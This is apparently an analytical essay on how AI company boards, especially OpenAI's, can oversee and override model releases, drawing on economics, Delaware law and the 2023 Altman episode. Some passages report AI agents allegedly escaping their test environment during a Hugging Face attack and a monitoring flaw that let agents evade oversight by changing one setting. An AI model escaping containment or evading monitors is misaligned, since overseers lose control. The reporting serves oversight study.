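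Adams and Ferreira also find that the problem disappears when one board advises and another monitors, as in some European countries, and suggest that a committee can partly separate the two roles. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee looks like such a committee, but nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the business's board. A CEO who shares facts with these directors to get their advice can't easily withhold the same facts when they act as monitors.

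### Asking for advice or handing over the decision

If close supervision has serious drawbacks, a board might do better to leave the decision entirely to the CEO. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares delegating a decision to a better-informed person with asking that person for advice and then deciding. An adviser who wants a different outcome will slant the advice, so the principal has to weigh the information lost this way against the control lost by delegating. Dessein found that delegating is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

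Taken at face value, this is a strong argument against overruling a CEO who broadly shares the board's aims. However, a board cannot fully commit to staying out of the CEO's decisions. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) argues that delegation inside an organisation is only ever informal, because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Delaware law gives most boards the same power over a CEO.

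Dessein's result also depends on the kind of decision. His principal chooses from a continuous range, such as how much to spend. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, studied a choice between two options, which is closer to a decision to release or hold a model. They found that delegating then has no advantage over asking for advice. When the conflict is small, an uninformed principal follows the recommendation anyway, so the outcome is the same. When the conflict is large and the principal would otherwise reject the project, she does better by keeping the decision and rejecting the project. A principal with some information of her own should keep the decision but follow the advice unless her own evidence is very strong. Informed directors should therefore make the final decision when the choice is between releasing and holding. Dessein's argument is stronger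 for matters of degree, such as how strict a safeguard should be or how many customers get early access.

A veto can also help without being used. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes Dessein's ranking by showing that a veto is better than delegation, however much the two sides disagree, if it leads the agent to drop poor projects he would otherwise have carried out and such projects are common enough. For example, a CEO might delay a doubtful launch because the board would probably block it, so no override would take place.

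Mylovanov (2005) proved that a principal can achieve any feasible result through a veto alone, provided she chooses well what happens after she uses it. Directors may well hesitate to veto a launch if the only alternative is an indefinite ban, but they could do so more easily if the agreed alternative were, say, a month of further tests.

Garfagnini and colleagues found that requiring both the agent and the principal to approve a project makes the agent less cautious, because the agent's approval counts only when the principal also has reason to agree. Similarly, experts who see a board committee as a second check may approve models they would have held back if the decision were theirs alone.

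### A worked example of an override to stop

This example illustrates how good directors' own information would have to be before they contradicted both the CEO and the experts. The numbers are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not estimates for any real company.

Suppose that 10% of models are unsafe, and that the experts flag 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 2,000 models, 200 are unsafe, and the experts flag 160 of these and clear 40. Of the 1,800 safe models, they flag 180 and clear 1,620. They clear 1,660 models in total, of which 40, or 2.4%, are unsafe.

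Let H be the expected harm from releasing an unsafe model and C the loss from needlessly blocking a safe one. If a board with no information of its own blocked all 1,660 models, it would avoid harm of 40H but lose 1,620C. It should therefore overrule the experts and block the models only if H is more than 1,620 ÷ 40 = 40.5 times C.

The directors could also have their own check, such as a test by an outside laboratory. A weak check flags 60% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones. Among the models that the experts cleared, it flags about 24 of the 40 unsafe models and 324 of the 1,620 safe ones, so the board should block a flagged model if H is more than 324 ÷ 24 = 13.5 times C. A strong check flags 90% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones, or about 36 unsafe and 81 safe models among those cleared, which lowers the ratio to 81 ÷ 36 = 2.25.

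| The board's own evidence, after the experts say "safe" | Unsafe models | Safe models | Chance the model is unsafe | Block if H is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1,620 | 2.4% | 40.5 times C |
| Weak check warns | 24 | 324 | 6.9% | 13.5 times C |
| Strong check warns | 36 | 81 | 30.8% | 2.25 times C |
| Weak check finds nothing | 16 | 1,296 | 1.2% | 81 times C |
| Strong check finds nothing | 4 | 1,539 | 0.3% | About 385 times C |

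A check is useful only if its result could change the decision. If H is ten times C, the board should release the model regardless of the weak check's result, so it doesn't need to run that check. The strong check would be worth running, because a warning from it would justify blocking the release.

Even after a warning from the strong check, the model is more likely to be safe than unsafe, by 81 to 36. Directors who are right to block such a model will therefore usually have blocked a safe one. They would have to defend the decision by pointing to the size of the harm they might have prevented, which is hard to do with staff who were confident, and probably right, that the model was safe.

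#### Why the check must be independent

These figures assume that the board's check and the experts make their mistakes independently. Suppose that the directors instead hire a consultant who reads only the experts' summary. For the 40 unsafe models that the experts missed, the summary contains the same reassuring findings as for the 1,620 safe ones. If the consultant objects to one summary in ten, the objections will cover about 4 unsafe models and 162 safe ones. That is 40.5 safe models for every unsafe one, the same ratio as before the review, so the board learns nothing from an objection. A careful reader may spot a gap in the reasoning slightly more often when the model is unsafe. But if the consultant objects to 12% of the unsafe models and 10% of the safe ones, the ratio falls only to 33.75.

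A CEO who has read the experts' report and accepted it adds little evidence beyond the report, so directors who disagree with both the CEO and the experts are often disagreeing with a single assessment.

An outside test can have the same weakness if it uses the experts' methods. The strong check misses 20 of the 200 unsafe models. If all 20 are among the 40 that the experts also missed, the check catches only half of those 40, and the ratio after a warning is 4.05 instead of 2.25. The weak check might catch none of the 40, because the experts might have already caught all 120 of the unsafe models it flags. Directors who commission a test should therefore ask whether it could find something the experts would overlook, as well as how accurate it is overall.

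### Judging the facts and judging acceptable risk

The directors in the example needed their own evidence to dispute the experts' estimate of danger. Directors may also accept the estimate and still disagree about what to do. If both sides put the chance that the model is unsafe at 2.4%, an expert who thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 20 times as bad as blocking a safe one should release it, while a director who thinks it would be 60 times as bad should block it.

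Garfagnini and colleagues state this as a general rule. A decision-maker should accept a project if the evidence for it is stronger than the prior odds that it is bad, times the ratio of the loss from accepting a bad project to the gain from accepting a good one. In the example, an expert is 4.5 times as likely to say "safe" about a safe model as about an unsafe one (90% against 20%), and the prior odds that the model is unsafe are one to nine, so the board should accept if H is no more than 4.5 × 9 = 40.5 times C. A person with more to gain from acceptance needs weaker evidence, so two people can read the same test results correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

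Experts in biology or computer security can estimate how likely an attack is and how many people it might kill, but their training gives them no special authority on whether people outside the company should bear that risk in exchange for the model's benefits. Directors have a better claim to decide this, since they are legally responsible for the company's purpose. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation excludes shareholders' returns from safety decisions, so its directors should also leave lost revenue out of C, which raises the ratio.

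This is the best justification for overruling a CEO who agrees with the experts, but it is easy to abuse. A director who disagrees about the facts but cannot fault the evidence might claim to be more cautious about risk instead. H also depends partly on facts. Suppose an unsafe model has a 1% chance of causing $300 billion in damage, which is within the range that OpenAI calls severe. H is then $3 billion. If a needless delay costs $100 million, the ratio is 30 and the board should release the model. At a 2% chance, the ratio is 60 and the board should block it. Whether the chance is 1% or 2% is a question for the experts, so a director who prefers the higher figure needs a reason.

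A board that believes H is 60 times C should block every model that the experts clear on evidence of this quality, not only the one that worries it. It would do better to tell the experts in advance how much risk it will accept, or to pay for better tests. It should also check how common unsafe models are. If 1% of models were unsafe, instead of 10%, the ratio of H to C needed to block without further evidence would rise from 40.5 to 445.5, and even this board should defer.

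A verdict of "safe" combines an estimate of the danger with a decision about how much danger to accept, without showing either separately. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group finds that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, it has judged both. The decision about how much danger to accept properly belongs to the board, and directors who want to make it need the group's estimates of likelihood and harm as well as its conclusion.

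### When the board wants to release a model that the experts would hold

With the same figures, it is much harder to justify overruling the CEO to release a model. The experts flag 340 of the 2,000 models, 160 unsafe and 180 safe. If the CEO holds back one of these and the board knows nothing more, the model has a 47% chance of being unsafe. Releasing all 340 would cause harm of 160H and avoid needless costs of 180C, so the board should order a release only if H is less than 180 ÷ 160 = 1.125 times C.

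If the weak check finds nothing wrong, 64 unsafe and 144 safe models remain, and the limit rises to 2.25 times C. If the strong check finds nothing wrong, 16 unsafe and 171 safe models remain, and the limit is about 10.7 times C. A board that believes H is 30 times C should therefore stop a release if either check gives a warning, but should never use these checks as grounds to order a release against the experts' advice.

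Waiting is also easier to reverse, which these figures leave out. A board can lift a hold next month if new tests are reassuring, but it may be unable to undo a release. Aghion and Tirole likewise treat doing nothing as an option with a known result, and conclude that an uninformed principal would never start a project on her own initiative. An uninformed board has a reason to ask for proof before approving a launch, but no comparable reason to order a launch.

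The case for proceeding is strongest when holding a model back is dangerous. If the model would help hospitals find and repair weaknesses that criminals are already exploiting, C includes the harm to patients while the company waits, and could be nearly as large as H. Directors may reasonably give those patients more weight than the experts do. They might also argue that the experts are too cautious, since people tend to blame an adviser more for a disaster than for a missed benefit. If the experts wrongly flagged 30% of safe models instead of 10%, their warnings would cover 160 unsafe and 540 safe models, and a board with no other evidence could order a release if H were less than about 3.4 times C.

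Directors would need a record of past false alarms to make that argument, and at an AI company the bias may well be towards launching. In Garfagnini and colleagues' analysis, an agent who leans towards acceptance recommends rejection only when the evidence is bad, so the principal has no reason to ignore that recommendation. If a CEO with a commercial interest in launching still agrees with the experts to hold a model back, the board has about the best reason it could have to wait.

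## How safety information reaches directors, and where it is lost

Directors who want to contradict both the CEO and the experts need their own evidence, but most of what they know about a model comes from people who work for the CEO. By the time a test result reaches the board, several people have summarised it, each for a different reader.

### From a test result to a board paper

An invented case shows how a finding can be lost without anyone lying. Testers let a new model attack 40 practice computer networks, and it breaks into 3 of them in the two hours allowed. In 9 other runs it is still making progress when time runs out. The evaluation team has a deadline, so it puts the 3 successes in its report and mentions the time limit in a note on methods. The advisory group asks about the limit, learns that longer runs would take two more weeks, and concludes that the model is probably below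 the company's danger threshold. The CEO's briefing has one line on cybersecurity, which says experts agree that the model is below the threshold. The directors get a list of coming launches with the words "no threshold crossed". They cannot tell that the model might have broken into 12 networks with more time, or that the advisory group said only that it was probably below the threshold.

Testers make the first selection when they choose which dangers to look for, how long to let the model try and which version to test. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since some of the most severe risks may arise while the company is still using the model internally. A board that looks at safety only before a launch can miss those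 risks too.

Sometimes safety information doesn't reach directors because the company itself doesn't have it. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment. It also alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. If so, even a perfect reporting line to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could not have warned directors in time. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem every major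 AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Staff can also pass on a reassuring fact without knowing how little it covers. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, tested part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws METR found. The system monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing a single setting could let an agent escape monitoring entirely. An executive could have sincerely told the board that Anthropic monitored its internal agents' traffic, and directors would have had no reason to ask how that traffic was labelled.

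OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) then turns the evidence into a recommendation. In doing so, it can easily leave out doubts that did not change the recommendation and disagreements that its chair settled.

Next, management decides how to present the matter to the board. When OpenAI made the SSC independent in 2024, it said company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. So the people whose decision the directors may reverse present the case for it, and can influence when the directors hear it. The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, has the right to see what OpenAI Group's directors see, but this doesn't help if management also left something out of those directors' papers.

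Charnock and colleagues point out that board minutes and incident reports can become subject to compelled disclosure once a company shares them with outsiders, which may make developers reluctant to share them. An executive who expects a lawsuit may be just as reluctant to put frank doubts in a board paper.

### What OpenAI's directors did not hear before November 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Helen Toner, then a director, said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter. She also said that Sam Altman, the CEO, had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so it was practically impossible for them to know how well those processes worked.

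The ChatGPT launch is weaker evidence of a safety failure than it sounds. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and developers had been using closely related models for months, so an executive could honestly have thought it too minor to bring to the board. But management was left to decide what was minor, and it misjudged a product that became the company's most important.

Two episodes involving GPT-4, a more capable model that OpenAI released in March 2023, bear more directly on safety. OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, had a joint deployment safety board, a panel of their own staff that was supposed to review new models before release. According to a 2025 report by Keach Hagey in *The Wall Street Journal*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the panel had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it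 had approved only one.

At about the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the panel's prior approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test secondhand to *The New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, then acknowledged that it had and that the panel had not reviewed it beforehand. According to Hagey, no executive mentioned the breach during a six-hour board meeting, but an employee stopped one of OpenAI's independent directors in a hallway afterward and asked about it.

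Altman said publicly that he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair after Altman's removal and return, responded to her by citing a law firm's review, which found that the old board had not dismissed Altman over concerns about product safety or security. That finding about the dismissal does not settle what directors knew about ChatGPT, the three approvals or the test in India.

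Toner's account is first-hand, but she was a party to the dispute. Hagey's account of the two GPT-4 episodes relies largely on people with a stake in that dispute. Microsoft's reversal is the best corroboration, because the company had no incentive to confirm the story. If these accounts are right, directors discovered the missing approvals only because one of them asked for the record, and they learned of the India test by chance.

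### The legal duty to have a reporting system

In *Caremark* (1996), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting important information to them, especially about compliance with the law. The Delaware Supreme Court explained in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that directors can breach this duty by completely failing to set up a reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. Either way, the plaintiff has to show bad faith, so directors who honestly tried to set up a system are not liable if it turns out to be a poor one.

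For years, courts almost always dismissed these claims at the outset. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave them a better chance. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring management to report on it. Managers had received alarming reports from inspectors and laboratories, while the board heard only favourable news. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Directors therefore had to try to set up a system for the board to monitor it, and could not rely on managers' routine compliance with food regulations.

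The Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people. At that early stage, the court had to accept the shareholders' well-supported allegations as true. They alleged that no board committee had direct responsibility for aircraft safety and that the board didn't discuss it regularly. They also alleged that management reported on safety when it chose to, mostly in connection with production and sales, and that employees' safety complaints had no route to the board.

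The directors also received little information after the first crash, in October 2018. The CEO told them the aircraft was safe, and their first call about the crash, which was optional, came more than three weeks later. They did not themselves investigate the software that had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down, and airlines kept flying the model until after the second crash, in March 2019. The court held that the shareholders could sue the directors both for having no reporting system and for ignoring the warning of the first crash.

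Even so, no court found the Boeing directors liable. They settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company. The directors faced embarrassment and years of litigation but apparently paid nothing themselves.

Safety is probably "mission critical" for an AI company, as it is for an ice cream maker, but directors can satisfy their duty to oversee it quite easily. A committee that meets regularly and receives safety reports would defeat most claims that the board had no oversight system, even if management's summaries left out what mattered. Shareholders who claim that directors ignored a warning must first show that the directors received it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A shareholder who wanted to hold directors responsible would need to find out how many of those incidents the SSC heard about and what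 it did about them.

Delaware courts have also been much less willing to apply this duty to business risks than to breaches of the law. A launch that proves dangerous but breaks no law might fall outside it. The duty gives directors a reason to ask for reports, but it doesn't require them to overrule anyone. A board that reads a worrying report, discusses it in good faith and agrees with the CEO has met its duty under *Caremark*.

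The duty may have more effect on executives. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also owe a duty of oversight, which includes reporting serious warning signs in their own area to their superiors or the board. A safety executive who withholds a finding could therefore be personally liable, although the plaintiff would again have to prove bad faith. A head of research could cite this risk when insisting that the board paper include a doubt.

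### Directors with technical expertise

Kolter has the training to ask why the testers stopped after two hours, while a director without it might not know that the time limit matters. Paul Christiano, the SSC's new member, should be even harder to satisfy with a summary. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. He has also tested AI models for the US government, at what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

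Neither director's expertise gives him a way around the CEO, since both still depend on what OpenAI gives them. The Foundation says Christiano currently advises CAISI, a government body, but will recuse himself there from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. This removes an obvious conflict of interest, but it also means he should not learn about OpenAI's models through the government's tests of them.

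An expert director can still make it riskier for management to leave something out. If Kolter or Christiano is likely to ask for the raw results, whoever writes the briefing has a reason to include the unfinished runs. But other directors may defer to these two as they otherwise would to the CEO. If both are satisfied, the rest of the board has little basis to keep objecting.

### A staff for the committee, and internal audit

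Committee members with other jobs can't read thousands of test records, but staff hired by the committee could. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was cautiously optimistic about the SSC, particularly if it "is actually able to hire staff and play a robust role". It is unclear whether the committee has hired anyone since.

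Two analysts with access to the test logs could have found the nine unfinished runs in the invented case within a day or so. They could also arrange an outside test when the committee doubted a result. But they would bypass the CEO only if the committee chose them, set their pay and could stop management from dismissing them. They would also need their own access to the company's systems, because if they had to ask the research department for each file, they would receive what the department selected.

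Internal audit is an older version of the same idea. Banks and large listed companies employ auditors who check whether the company's controls work and who report to the board, usually through its audit committee. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), by the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett, proposes that AI companies do this for safety. Internal auditors could find weak risk management practices, give directors a more accurate picture of current risk, and act as a contact for whistleblowers.

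Of the remedies that use a company's own employees, internal audit most reliably gets information past the CEO, because the auditors' main reports go to the board by design. In a well-run system, the board also approves the chief auditor's appointment, pay and dismissal. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise ineffective practices. That last condition is hard to meet at an AI company, because few people understand the tests and most of them would rather run tests than audit them.

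Auditors are also better at checking whether staff followed a procedure than at judging whether the procedure was right. They could confirm that the testers ran every required test and that the report matched the logs, but they would have more difficulty judging whether two hours was long enough. The internal teams and board committees that companies promised in the White House accord of September 2026 could come close to what Schuett proposes if the teams report to the committee without management editing their findings first.

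### Employees who speak to directors

The easiest way for safety information to bypass the CEO is for someone who worked on the model to talk to a director. Directors reportedly heard about the India test this way. Ilya Sutskever testified in October 2025 that in 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, at their request, using an email set to disappear. He also testified that much of the memo's evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and that he had relied on second-hand knowledge. Staff who go to directors privately give them information that management has not filtered but that nobody has checked.

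Employees also have to believe they can speak safely. In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC, the SAG and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. The researchers argued that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly or to work closely with outside safety organisations.

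Korbak was the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, he wrote on X that OpenAI told him orally it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, and gave him no details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by humans. He said OpenAI accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked IT to remove that access, and had reported the mistake within minutes.

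OpenAI gave a different account. In an October 9 statement, which Financial Express printed in full, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement to NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, the company added that all three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a post quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, Balesni maintained that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interest.

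Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they have not seen it. According to the letter, Balesni had been working "in coordination and discussion with board members", so at least some directors had direct contact with a safety researcher in 2026. The three researchers also mentioned rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them. If employees believe they can lose their jobs over a document connected with directors, fewer will approach a director, even if the rumour is false.

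The letter was also a test of whether the safety bodies would respond to a direct appeal. The known replies came from OpenAI's research leaders and press office, who said they agreed with the researchers' recommendations. No public response from the board or the SSC has surfaced. Directors may have looked into the dismissals privately, and might have good reasons not to discuss individual employees. But they could have answered the letter's request for clear rules on working with outside organisations without taking a position on the dismissals.

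OpenAI could adopt a rule that any employee may send a safety document to the board's Safety and Security Committee without permission. It could also require the committee's agreement before the company dismisses a member of its safety staff. Whistleblower laws already protect some of these reports, but a researcher who merely disagrees with a summary written for directors may not think of herself as a whistleblower.

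### Outside assessors inside the company

In September 2026 the CEOs of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company with nearly as much access as an employee. Other industries have done this for decades. US nuclear power plants, for example, each have at least two resident government inspectors.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already let outside evaluators examine their systems on a small scale. In METR's March pilot at Anthropic, one evaluator spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring system. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. Charnock and colleagues note that the evaluators at OpenAI could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. The evaluators also had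 so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, promised ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. It is harder to establish what Anthropic has done since. OpenAI announced its programme on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organisations:

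| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later, under a preliminary agreement, its monitoring |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests after training |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

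ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the assessors may use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, which goes well beyond testing a finished product. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

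The assessors have less freedom to talk to staff. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in the same report that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's September promise of "employee-like access" an overpromise that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

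These restrictions matter most for findings that get lost on the way to the board. Charnock and colleagues argue that staff often know things about a safety system that nobody has written down, and that interviews let an evaluator compare the official account with employees' experience. The tester who noticed the nine unfinished runs would be the ideal person to interview. If she needs approval to talk, or has just seen colleagues lose their jobs after working closely with METR, she may keep quiet.

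OpenAI also has some control over what the assessors publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation of its terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised.

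The main question for directors is who hears about a serious problem first. Charnock and colleagues consider four arrangements: no formal procedure, referral to a senior safety employee, referral to an independent body such as the board, and referral to a government. They recommend that a senior employee review the findings and be accountable for the company's response, and that serious or unresolved concerns then go to the board or a body such as the SSC or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under this arrangement, the CEO could influence that employee's response but could not prevent an unresolved concern from reaching directors.

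Publication alone is a slow way to inform directors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI set out for outside assessors in September include giving the company time to fix problems before they become public. That is sensible when publishing a weakness would help attackers, but a director may need the finding before a launch that is days away. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so some of the most useful evidence may go first to people who report to the CEO.

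The SSC's power to require safety measures is probably broad enough for it to demand the assessors' unredacted drafts instead of waiting for the published versions. It could also ask to meet the assessors without executives in the room.

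## Whether directors are independent and can withstand the reaction

Directors with good evidence against a launch still have to vote on it and then deal with the reaction. This is easier for directors who have no job at the company and no tie to its CEO. An override also depends on whether anyone can replace the directors who vote for it, and on whether the company can keep running if staff, investors and partners side with the CEO. The four OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 agreed four days later to take him back, even though three of them had no job or shares at the company and no shareholder could vote them out.

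### How OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back

In the autumn of 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and president Greg Brockman, who also chaired the board. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner. Three other directors had left earlier that year and the board had not replaced them, so four votes were enough to dismiss the CEO.

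That October, two executives brought serious allegations about Altman to the directors. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'* (Zeff, 2024) reports Toner's account that the executives said they could not trust him. Toner also said that Altman tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared the launch of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back an early model. In *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), she said all four directors who dismissed him had stopped believing what he told them. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's questions about her account.

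The four prepared in secret because, Toner said, they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. On Friday, November 17, Altman joined a noon video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. OpenAI made Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, interim CEO. It announced that Brockman would lose the chair but stay as president. Fortune (2023) reported that he quit the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

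The directors said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but they gave no examples. The next day Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision came from a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Employees therefore heard more about the reasons from Lightcap, who wanted Altman back, than from the directors.

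Executives and investors spent the weekend pressing the directors to reverse the decision. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reported Toner's complaint that a company lawyer had used an "intimidation" tactic on her. By her account, he said the directors had to resign immediately because they would breach their legal duties if OpenAI fell apart. She thought this ignored the non-profit's mission, which came before the company's survival. Talks about Altman's return failed on Sunday, and the board replaced Murati, who had sided with him, with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch. That night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there.

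On Monday 505 employees, more than 70% of the staff according to The New Republic's *The (Open)AI Apocalypse is Here*, signed a letter to the board. They threatened to join Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs, unless every director resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. More than 700 people eventually signed. Murati signed, although she had supplied much of the evidence in Sutskever's memo about Altman. Sutskever also signed, and wrote the same day that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

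Many employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell shares in a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. This motive can't be separated from loyalty to Altman or fear for the company. Toner's explanation was that staff had heard OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned immediately. An employee who believed that had reason to sign regardless of her opinion of Altman.

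Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides announced a settlement. Altman returned as CEO with a new initial board of D'Angelo, the economist Larry Summers, and former Salesforce co-CEO Bret Taylor. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. As concessions to the outgoing directors, Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats for the time being, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened.

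The law firm WilmerHale carried out that investigation. It interviewed dozens of people, examined more than 30,000 documents and finished in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry, warning to important stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company. In his October 2025 testimony, Sutskever also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

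Altman regained his board seat when the investigation ended. OpenAI did not publish WilmerHale's report, and according to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley complained that the company had not shared it internally either. Outsiders therefore have to rely on a summary by the board that replaced the one under investigation.

### What a narrower decision would provoke

The events of November 2023 are weak evidence of what would happen if a board delayed a launch on safety grounds, because staff were never asked to choose between launching a product and avoiding a documented danger. The directors removed a popular CEO without publicly citing a safety finding, and Lightcap and WilmerHale both said that no such finding was behind the decision. Toner has connected the dismissal to safety only indirectly, by saying that the board could not trust what Altman told it about OpenAI's safety processes.

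A one-month delay would threaten employees much less than firing the CEO, because they would keep their CEO, their jobs and their shares. Few would leave for Microsoft over a postponed launch, and the threat to leave worked in 2023 partly because Altman was already going there. Directors who delay a launch can also give staff a specific reason and an end date, such as a test failure that engineers expect to fix in four weeks. It is much harder to explain to 700 people why four directors no longer trust the CEO, particularly if the evidence came from colleagues who don't want Altman to know they provided it.

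Business partners might object more strongly to a delay than staff would. A cloud company that has reserved computing capacity for the launch, or a customer that has built a product around the new model, loses money each week the launch is delayed. But these partners can't easily take the company's staff with them, and many would also suffer if the model caused serious harm.

The main danger for directors is that the CEO will treat the override as a test of confidence and threaten to resign. This would turn a dispute about one model into a dispute about who runs the company, and the directors could face the same threats from staff as in 2023. The CEO may not need to make the threat, since directors who remember 2023 can anticipate it. Still, a CEO who quit over a short safety delay would have to explain why he would rather leave than run more tests, and a new employer might not want its products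 associated with that explanation.

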